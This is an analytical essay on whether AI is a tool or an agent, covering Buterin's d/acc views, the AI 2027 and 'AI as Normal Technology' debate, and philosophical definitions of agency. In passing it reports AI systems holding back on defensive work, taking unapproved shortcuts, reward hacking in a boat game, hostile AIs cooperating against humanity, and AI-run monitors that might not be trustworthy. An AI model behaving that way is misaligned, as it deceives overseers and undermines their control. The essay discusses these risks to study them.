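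Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in this ending nobody learns to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people could not have a loyal AI on every phone, however much they wanted one. He also expected the leading companies to merge or outcompete their rivals, and thought a well-behaved AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, predicting that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the defences and when. But Kokotajlo agreed that relying on one dominant AI is dangerous and that hostility to open source carries risks, and he admitted that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one he had helped to write.

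Others in the discussion doubted that more AIs would mean more defenders. Abram Demski pointed out that the AIs would be inventing the defensive technology, and that they could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version. Hundreds of companies might not help if they all trained their models on similar data with similar methods. Lukas Finnveden added that several hostile superintelligences might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of the delusions some had developed after long conversations with chatbots. His example shows that defences can arrive late even when the technology to build them is close at hand, though a small and unexpected harm may be a poor guide to how people would respond to a threat to everyone.

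Tom Davidson partly defended Buterin, arguing that a six-month lead in software need not be decisive because factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build. He also suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back. The company could ask the AI and human experts to each list the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo answered that a missing idea rarely proves bad faith. He said people could already list reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining too much power, and the company is not carrying most of them out, but there is no general agreement that this makes it sinister.

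The disagreement is about whether there would be a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as the leading one. If there were, Buterin's calculations would matter a good deal; otherwise, the filters and sensors would depend on the system they were supposed to resist. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin himself had questioned whether competitors would stay close to one another once one of them found a way to improve its AI much faster.

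### Feedback distance

On 17 February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced the Automaton, an AI that he said could cover its own costs, improve itself and replicate without a human. Two days later Buterin replied that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" was bad for the world, as quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. He wrote that for now this produced "slop" that solved nobody's problems, and that it would maximise the risk of an irreversible outcome once AI became truly dangerous.

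Buterin did not define feedback distance, but a natural reading is how much an AI does before a person's reaction can change what it does next. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases a day and has misunderstood what its owner wants. An owner who checks the results every evening can correct it after at most about 1,000 bad purchases, but with monthly checks the total could reach about 30,000, and some of the sellers may have closed by then.

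In 2023 Buterin had wanted to use brain interfaces to shorten the loop between people and AI, and he was now criticising someone for lengthening it. The concern was the same, but feedback distance is a matter of degree, whereas being a new form of life sounds all-or-nothing. An ordinary coding agent that works overnight has a longer feedback distance than a chatbot, but nobody would call it a life form.

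Feedback distance also cannot fully explain the danger. A pacemaker is useful because it works for years with hardly any attention from its owner, and it does not pose the same danger because it does one narrow job and cannot make far-reaching plans. Buterin's warning applied to the time when AI becomes "powerful enough to be truly dangerous", so his explanation of why the distance matters still depended on AI's ability. By 2026 independence had become his main subject, but intelligence remained part of the argument.

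Buterin also mocked the claim that the Automaton was sovereign. According to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, he pointed out that it ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that it encouraged people to ignore their dependence on central companies. Freeing the Automaton from those companies would have addressed this criticism, but it would also have made the Automaton harder to switch off, adding to his concern about independent AI.

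Others close to d/acc draw the line elsewhere or not at all. In the January 2025 essay, Buterin mentioned people who call themselves d/acc but say their focus is "OFFENSE", and a larger group excited about decentralised AI but paying little attention to defence. For them the important boundary is between AI that a few companies control and AI that anyone can run. Buterin replied that spreading AI widely may prevent a human dictatorship but does not protect humanity from losing power to AIs. There is a similar division within Ethereum. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* noted that a proposal called ERC-8004 reflects growing interest in markets where AI agents deal with one another on the network.

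### Who controls the AI

In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a recording posted that April, Buterin and Guillaume Verdon debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, and how concentrated power and open source affect who benefits. a16z crypto summarized one side as going faster because progress is the only path, and the other as accelerating carefully because people might otherwise lose control. The two men had less reason to argue about whether AI could become more than a tool, since the founding notes of e/acc present that possibility as welcome. Steering still matters to the AI exception because the exception is partly advice about which kind of AI to build, and that advice would be useless if nobody could choose. In his reply to Wen, Buterin had accepted that exponential growth would happen whatever anyone did, but he thought people could still influence its direction.

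A month later, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed the risk of relying too much on automated systems and the value of continuing to think for oneself. Tools pose this risk too. Someone who lets an assistant make every decision can lose the habit of deciding, even if the assistant always follows instructions.

By November 2026 Buterin was writing mostly about the people who build AI. *Contra Scott on SURA* describes two schools of thought. One expects AI to be as large a change as the Industrial Revolution or the internet without yet replacing everything humans do. The other thinks superintelligence capable of destroying the world may be less than three years away. Buterin claimed only medium confidence in any of his views on this and did not rest his case on either forecast. If the first school is right, he thought, it is natural to want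 everyone to share in something so important. If the second is right, it is natural to be appalled that people who believe it are still building the technology at full speed.

Buterin was criticizing a strategy that Scott Alexander calls Plan C. Companies that take safety seriously would race to get as far ahead as possible, pause together just before AI became dangerously superintelligent, and use their lead to make it safe. They would release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin argued that in practice this is the same as an openly nationalist race, because each side believes that it is the good side and must therefore win. If several companies followed the plan, each could come to see the others as the threat. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said that he would much prefer a pause that everyone agreed to, including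 governments, and that a pause among the most careful companies was only his second choice. He accepted that those companies might fail to arrange one.

Buterin's alternative follows from his answer to *AI 2027*. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reported that he wanted many groups to have defensive AI, and that he suggested dividing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, between several countries so that no single organisation held them all. He also expressed sympathy for companies that publish their weights for anyone to use. Publishing weights would narrow the leader's advantage, but it conflicts with what he told Wen in February, because anyone with a capable model's weights and enough hardware can run it without OpenAI or Anthropic and give it as long a feedback distance as they like.

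## The opposing view that AI is normal technology

Many people who share Buterin's optimism about technology see no reason to make an exception for AI. Andreessen put this view most bluntly in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you," he wrote (reprinted in Fortune, 2023), because it is not alive and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He called the idea that AI might develop a mind of its own "a superstitious handwave" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

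Having goals depends less on being alive than Andreessen assumes. A heat-seeking missile is not alive, but it follows its target, and a pilot has to treat it as something that is pursuing the aircraft. Ownership doesn't settle the matter either, since people own racehorses, which have goals of their own. The toaster comparison fits the chatbots of 2023 better than the agents that came later. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested such agents, which nobody supposes are alive, some took unapproved shortcuts to finish a task.

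Andreessen has always thought AI was important. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) note that he has also called it "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", and they complain that writers on AGI treat AGI as something that will dissolve human institutions. The more careful case against the AI exception starts from those institutions.

### Description, prediction and prescription

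Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It happened to come out two weeks after *AI 2027*, and readers have treated the two as rivals ever since. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean minor or harmless. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes harms from normal technologies, such as the bubbles and monopolies that railways produced and the dangers of coal mines and meatpacking plants before regulators caught up. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the habit, common to optimists and pessimists, of treating AI as "akin to a separate species". Buterin's phrase "new apex species" is a clear example.

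Narayanan and Kapoor intend "AI is normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. Buterin accepts the description, having said in 2024 that AI had so far been entirely a tool, but he doubts the prediction. He urges developers to keep AI a tool by building mecha suits, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor largely expect AI to remain a tool anyway. Unlike him, they think people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

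The word "normal" has caused much confusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they meant people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that technologies divide into normal and abnormal ones. They would have preferred to call their essay "AI as Technology", but doubted that this would convey their disagreement with people who think AI exceptional. A legal scholar writing for Jotwell predicted that the label would lead to "constructive misinterpretation", and noted that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Watters (2026) objected to the label itself in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education.

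According to the guide, the core of the thesis is that a long chain of causes separates an advance in AI from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology to anyone who shares it. Buterin could accept it too, but he would dispute two stronger claims they add, that the process is slow and that people will stay in control.

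### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted the first of these claims from economic research on how inventions spread. They divide the process into four stages, which Narayanan illustrated with software in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026):

1. **Methods.** Researchers build more capable models. This is the fast stage.
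2. **Applications.** Companies turn the models into products that people can use, such as coding agents.
3. **Early adoption.** Users find out what the products are good for. Programmers began with "vibe coding", in which they mostly described what they wanted and accepted the result, and later developed more disciplined methods.
4. **Adaptation.** Organisations, professions and laws change to suit the technology. Narayanan speculates that teams might one day have software made just for them, and that the software company might disappear.

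Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software. His main evidence is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory ran on one massive engine, which drove machines throughout the building with gears and belts. Owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and left everything else alone, which did not work well. The benefits came once they realised that they could send power to wherever a machine stood. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, along an assembly line, but they also had to hire and train people differently, and labour laws had to change. Narayanan says this took 40 years. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, cites the economic historian Paul David's estimate of nearly half a century from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s.

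Better dynamos would not have shortened the wait much, because dynamos were not causing the delay in factories. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect AI's effects to be gradual even if models keep improving rapidly. They wrote in the guide that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. By this reasoning, even a famous proof by an AI would not be evidence against it, since the proof would belong to the first stage.

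Proponents of this view point to the gap between trying AI and relying on it. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, reported that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In dangerous work, caution slows adoption further. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

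*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, counters that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions before it can install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. These figures are so far apart that they must measure different things, and each side has chosen the one that supports its case.

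The AI Futures Project also thinks that AI companies, governments and armed forces are the only users who matter much for its forecast. An AI company can use its new model the day it is finished, without waiting for hospitals to change. Unlike electricity, a sufficiently capable AI might also help rearrange a factory, in which case the fourth stage would no longer run at the speed it did for earlier technologies.

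Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, its speed is weak evidence of whether it is a tool or an agent. A city could hire only a few dozen foreign mercenaries a year and they would still have interests of their own, while smartphones are tools even though people bought them very quickly. Slow adoption matters to the AI exception because it gives people time to notice problems and build defences, which Buterin also wanted.

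### Intelligence and power

The other claim, that people will keep control, bears directly on Buterin's fear of a more capable mind. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence matters much less than power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have much the same brains as their ancestors on the savannah but far more power, because they have accumulated tools, knowledge and institutions. An AI would compete with people who also have AI, so ranking it above humans, as humans rank above monkeys, is the wrong comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which an AI would be more intelligent than people working with its help.

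Narayanan and Kapoor accept that chess is a counterexample but predict that few real-world tasks will turn out the same way. They offer two tasks as tests of this prediction. One is forecasting events such as elections, which they think depend so much on chance that trained people with simple software are already close to the best possible result. The other is persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, Buterin's story of the slave and the eight-year-old is a poor guide to how a superintelligent machine would fare with trained adults.

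The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to expect them at the human level. It compares that expectation to learning that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles per hour and concluding that nothing in the universe can go faster. A reader replied that athletic records improve by ever smaller margins, as they would if a limit were near. Neither analogy shows where the limits lie for forecasting and persuasion, the examples Narayanan and Kapoor use, and only experiments could settle that.

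A clever AI system can change very little without money, accounts, machines or allies. People could give it these, or it could take them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to give them cautiously. They argue that a system will have to work reliably on less important decisions before anybody trusts it with important ones, and a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early. They also stress that many limits on AI's power are outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, however quickly an AI invents a drug, somebody still has to run clinical trials.

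On this view, people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of training a system so that it reliably behaves as people intend. Auditors test it before release, monitors watch it for odd behaviour, and administrators give it access only to what its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the defence against phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. Companies filter incoming mail and warn people about malicious websites, rather than trying to make an email program that refuses to write a dishonest message.

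Narayanan and Kapoor oppose requiring a person to approve everything an AI does. They think this would waste most of the benefit of automation, so the person would either start approving things without real review or lose to a competitor with a less safe system. Buterin said nearly the same in 2023 and concluded that humans would end up in a secondary role, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human work will increasingly consist of supervising AI. In the keynote, Narayanan compared the worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls the crane but does none of the lifting. He estimated that writing code was about a third of a software engineer's job, and that the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI reduced the coding time to nothing, two-thirds of the work would remain, so an engineer could produce at most one and a half times as much.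 He also expects people to stay involved because agents' reliability has improved far more slowly than their ability.

But a crane does not choose what to lift. An agent that could both decide what to build and build it would leave the operator with much less to do, and the arithmetic does not rule out making one.

### Power that people give away

The caution that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on is not universal. The AI Futures Project's favourite counterexample is Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. In 2025 a poorly tested update led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned. The project also cites the tariffs the US government announced in April 2025. The rates made little economic sense but matched the results of a method that four popular chatbots suggested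 when asked how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI and would not say who had done the calculation.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor note that doctors mostly use AI for routine tasks such as transcribing notes, and that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage them from handing over decisions. But a politician's staff faces no comparable constraints. An even larger gap is military AI, which they explicitly left out of their essay because so much of it is secret. Their confidence that people will grant AI power slowly therefore does not cover armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

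The AI Futures Project also doubts that ordinary security would hold against a very capable AI. A company can rely on its spam filter because it can be certain the filter isn't helping the spammers. An intelligence agency needs more than good passwords, because its own officers might be working for the enemy. If AI systems run the audits and the monitoring, people have to consider the same risk with those systems, and alignment matters again. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that today's AI is nothing like an enemy agent. The project mostly agrees, and thinks their methods would be valuable while AI is roughly at the human level, but objects that AI will not stay at that level.

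### Clark's creature

Other critics dispute the description of present AI. In a speech at a conference in Berkeley, published in the newsletter *Import AI 431*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Clark, 2025). He said that as a child he saw frightening shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be clothes on a chair when he turned on the light, but that when people turn on the light with AI, they find that the creatures are real. His company sells AI, but he was arguing against people who find it reassuring to call AI a tool.

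His first reason was that developers set up the conditions for a large model to grow, rather than designing it part by part, and the result is more complex than anything they could have planned. He also cited Anthropic's tests of its model Sonnet 4.5, which had found more signs of situational awareness, meaning that the model sometimes acted as if it knew what it was. Finally, he recalled a 2016 experiment in which OpenAI trained a program to steer a boat in a video game. The program learned to circle endlessly through the same targets, crashing into walls and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race.

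Clark's reasons support the claim that AI is mysterious better than the claim that it is a creature. Aspirin was an ordinary drug even though doctors prescribed it for some seventy years before anybody knew how it worked. The boat is better evidence, because the program persistently pursued something its makers had not intended, but it could not leave the game or stop anyone from switching it off. Clark added that his argument does not depend on whether AI is sentient, since behaviour that people can neither explain nor predict is frightening either way. This is a good answer to Andreessen, who thought that a thing had to be alive to be dangerous in this way. It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who never relied on AI being simple, and who allow that a single user may find it helpful to think of a chatbot as an intern or a tutor.

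### The joint statement

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. The group defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, operate autonomously and coordinate with other AIs at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, but that strong AGI would not be normal at all if somebody developed and deployed it within the next decade.

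This is a larger concession to Buterin than the original essay's title suggests, because the definition includes autonomy. Both sides accept that a possible kind of AI, much like the one he fears, would not be comparable to electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can make it in a laboratory by building larger models. They expect it would have to learn through long contact with the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. They think their framework might still be useful if it arrived gradually enough.

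theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do, only better. That may well be true of the argument about jobs. It is not true of the argument about control, since an AI could have every human skill and still act only on somebody's instructions. The main differences are these:

| | Narayanan and Kapoor | The *AI 2027* authors | Buterin |
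|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of thing is AI? | A tool, as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan | Mostly a tool until around strong AGI, then possibly an adversary | A tool so far, but it could become a new form of life |
| How fast will it change society? | Over decades, because institutions change slowly | Within years, once AI automates AI research | He is unsure and would prefer it to be slow |
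| Who will hold power? | People and organisations | Whoever has the most advanced AI, or the AI itself | It depends on how far ahead the leader is and how well others have prepared |

Forecasts of how fast AI will advance have shifted considerably. At the time of the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median estimate for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, all later than their estimates when they published *AI 2027*. A year after the statement, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil, who debated him, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Everyone who signed the statement had expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI exceeded that expectation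 within a year, at least in mathematics.

The signatories agreed on much of what should be done. They accepted that nobody has solved alignment for current AI, that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned, and that AI should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They wanted companies to be more open and to protect whistleblowers better, and they thought a rapid jump in AI's abilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

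### Resilience and the condition on the framework

Narayanan and Kapoor's general policy for catastrophic risks is resilience, which means acting now so that society can cope better with unforeseen developments. They argue that people can shift the balance between offence and defence by investing in defensive uses of AI, and that restricting the technology is the wrong approach. They also want to prevent power from becoming concentrated, which often means making powerful AI more widely available. Most of this closely resembles d/acc, which Buterin arrived at while believing that AI may be a new kind of mind. People can therefore support resilience without deciding what AI is.

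Buterin disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about emergencies. He would accept an emergency cut in the world's computing power, whereas they think drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI widely makes it easier to respond to a crisis at all. It asks whether a government that needed to tighten sanctions on terrorists quickly would rather deal with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

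The resilience programme also has some internal tension. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a non-profit that will study what slows AI's effects on society. They want to remove some of the obstacles, for instance by finding faster and more efficient ways to test drugs. This is sensible, since people die waiting for treatments that are still in trials. But the institutions that delay AI's benefits are also among the outside limits meant to restrain its power, so reformers will have to reduce the delays without removing those limits.

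Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more explicit about the condition on which their view depends. In the 2025 guide they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, but added in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong in that case. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He then explained why the prospect does not worry him much. Still, nobody attaches such a condition to a claim about electricity. As Thompson observes, cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. STABL's research plans begin with how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, so Narayanan and Kapoor will be looking for the evidence most likely to prove them wrong.

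## Autonomy, goal-directedness and interests as three meanings of agency

People who argue about whether AI is a tool or an agent often mean different things by "agent". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. In one from 1997, an agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while in another from 1999, it acts to meet its "design objectives". A driverless car fits the second definition much better than the first.

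"Agency" can mean that a system works without supervision (autonomy), aims at some outcome (goal-directedness), or has something of its own to gain or lose (independent interests). With one possible exception, having one of these does not guarantee having another. Buterin's warning that AI could compete with humanity depends much more on some of these than on others.

### Autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They grade it on six levels, adapted from a scale that engineers use for self-driving cars:

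- **A.0:** the system does only what the person in charge dictates.
- **A.1:** it performs a single task automatically.
- **A.2:** it performs several tasks, while a person stays ready to take over.
- **A.3:** it does most things independently but needs a person's input on critical decisions.
- **A.4:** it does everything by itself in certain circumstances, with human oversight outside them.
- **A.5:** it does everything without oversight.

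Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2 for autonomy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to software tools at A.3 and a Waymo driverless car at A.4. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, also gets A.3, because people only start and end its games and deal with technical problems. A Go program and a general assistant can therefore have the same level of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record the difference between them on separate scales for the range of tasks a system can do, the complexity of its goals and how much it can affect its surroundings.

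Their levels don't measure how long a system operates on its own. A thermostat does one thing, which would put it at A.1, but it may run untouched for twenty years. Buterin was worried about AIs that act on complicated plans for days, so he needs a definition that covers both how long a system acts without human input and the range of situations in which it can do so. A system that scores high on only one of these measures is usually harmless.

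Autonomy also depends on what people allow. A company could make its agents much more autonomous by removing an approval step, without changing the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an agent to have human-like mental states. They point out that a robot can find its way around a room without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

### Goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed an influential way to decide whether something has goals. Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to predict its next move. You could in principle work it out from the physics of the circuits or from the program, but in practice you assume that the computer wants to win and look for a good move. Dennett called this last approach the intentional stance. He thought people are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps predict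 its behavior.

This makes it easy for something to count as having a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Someone who assumed the rock was trying to stop the water would predict the flow correctly, but the rock is not trying to do anything. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and the water would run past it. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit, by contrast, would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

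They illustrate this with a mouse on ice. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares, with a 90% chance that there is cheese on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 if it heads left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice will head left to end up on the right. The mouse changes its behaviour because its actions now have a different effect, even though the cheese is still just as likely to be on the right.

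Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, because it does not adapt when its actions have a different effect. A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heater on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warmer. If someone opens a window, it leaves the heater on for longer, which looks like the pursuit of a goal. But if someone connects the same switch to a cooler, the thermostat turns the cooler on at 18°C, the room gets colder, and the thermostat never turns it off. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known about the cooler.

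They reach the same conclusion about most reinforcement-learning programs. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished program generally does not, because it no longer adapts. This gives some support to Andreessen's view that AI has no goals except those of the people who make it. Language-model agents are harder to classify. The model stays fixed after training, but an agent that runs a command and sees that it deleted a file can choose a different command next time. It can therefore adapt to at least some changes in what its actions do without being retrained.

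Goal-directedness can also be a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number by comparing two predictions of a system's behaviour, one that assumes a particular goal and one that assumes random choice. In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

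1. Assume that the mouse wants the cheese but may be bad at getting it. The predicted chance that it goes towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). At β = 0 this is a coin toss, and as β grows it approaches certainty. The value that fits the mouse best is β = ln 2, which gives 0.8.
2. Score each prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. The goal-based prediction gets 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the coin toss gets ln 0.5 = −0.69.
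3. Subtract the second score from the first, which gives 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score the same, because the cheese explains its movements equally well. Success at an easy goal earns a lower score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, the score of the best behaviour fell because more kinds of behaviour would have reached the target anyway.

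The two approaches disagree about the thermostat. A thermostat that always switches at the right temperature behaves exactly as a system aiming at 20°C would, so it should get the highest possible score from MacDermott and colleagues, but Kenton and colleagues deny that it is an agent. The score reflects behaviour only in the conditions where it was measured, and connecting the thermostat to a cooler creates a new condition. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from apparent ones. The causal test seems better for judging whether an AI is dangerous, because the danger depends on how the system would respond when people try to stop it.

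The score also depends on which outcome the researchers choose. If they choose the system's own actions, any fully predictable system gets the maximum score, so there is little point in measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both this measure and attempts to find goals inside a model, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

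Even if that conclusion is right, the idea can still be useful. A description that predicts what a burglar will do after a bank changes its locks helps the bank, even if another description also fits. The more practical difficulty is that people may look for the wrong goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system can score low because nobody thought to measure the outcome it was pursuing.

### Interests of its own

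A chess engine pursues checkmate, but it is hard to see how losing could be bad for the engine. Philosophers disagree about what a system would need for things to go well or badly for it.

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde draw on biology to set three conditions for being an agent at all. A system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and act according to its own norms. They test these conditions on cases that fall just short. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body but serve no norm. A kitten being warmed by its mother benefits by its own norms, but the mother is the active source of the warming. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

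Barandiaran and colleagues trace these norms to self-maintenance. A bacterium consists of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation, and it dies if it stops exchanging matter and energy with its environment. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. Unlike a planet, which cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, a bacterium can fail to keep itself going. With a robot, the designer or an observer usually decides what counts as failure.

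Barandiaran and colleagues call a self-maintaining organisation "autonomous", whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the word for a system that needs little supervision. A driverless car is highly autonomous in the second sense, but it does not maintain itself, because driving does not rebuild its battery or tyres.

Their definition does not exclude machines. They hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that the processes that maintain one another need not be chemical. The self-sufficient population of AIs that Cotra described, with its own power stations, chip factories and robots, would probably qualify, because its parts would depend on one another and the whole would have to keep obtaining energy and materials to survive. A coding agent on a rented server would not qualify, since people keep the server running whether or not the agent does its job well.

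On another view, desires are enough for having interests. If your life goes better when you get what you want, then anything that really wants something has a stake in what happens, whether or not it maintains itself. A desire instilled by a company still counts, just as people's desires are their own even though many come from evolution and upbringing. It is hard to say what a desire is beyond a stable goal that guides behaviour. If it is nothing more, then any sufficiently capable goal-directed system has interests, which is the exception to the claim that none of the three notions implies another. People who reject that result usually say that desires must involve feeling, or at least that satisfying them must matter to whoever has them.

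The third view makes consciousness the requirement for having interests. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that a schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does not act against its interests, because the stone cannot suffer, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. By this standard, a bacterium has no interests even though it acts to stay alive, and neither does an AI that feels nothing. An AI that could suffer would have interests even if it ran for one minute and never pursued a plan.

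### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds nearly the opposite of Buterin's view that AI is a new type of mind. He thinks AI is a new kind of agency without a mind, as the title of his *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) indicates. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, describes AI systems as acting effectively and solving problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Floridi thinks AI has shown that acting intelligently doesn't require being intelligent, although people have always assumed it does.

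A storm also has large effects without understanding anything, so Floridi has to explain why AI counts as an agent and a storm does not. In 2004 he and J. W. Sanders proposed that an agent interacts with its environment, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. The last condition excludes storms, which do not learn new rules, but it is close to the adaptability that Kenton and colleagues require. A system that adapts its methods to reach an outcome has a goal in their sense, even if it has no intention in Floridi's.

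It is hard to see what an AI could do to prove Floridi wrong, since he could describe even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as success without understanding. His view also offers little reassurance about safety, because if effective action does not require understanding, an AI might outmanoeuvre people without understanding anything.

Floridi's critics object to the word "agency". Wong (2025) complains that writers on the subject, Floridi included, assume that artificial systems can act, without asking whether artificial agency is possible. *The unintelligent agency of generative AI* (2023) objects that ChatGPT is not free-standing, since companies with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct it. Buterin similarly noted that the Automaton relies on OpenAI and Anthropic. This objection concerns autonomy and applies only as long as a company monitors and directs the model,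 so it has less force against a model that someone downloads and runs alone.

### Hard cases

The following table applies the three notions to a range of cases. Some of the entries are open to argument.

| Case | Autonomy | Goal-directedness | Interests of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Runs for years, but at one task | High on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, absent on Kenton and colleagues' test | None |
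| Chess engine | Chooses its moves, in games that people start | Strong on the board, none beyond it | None, unless aiming to win counts as a desire |
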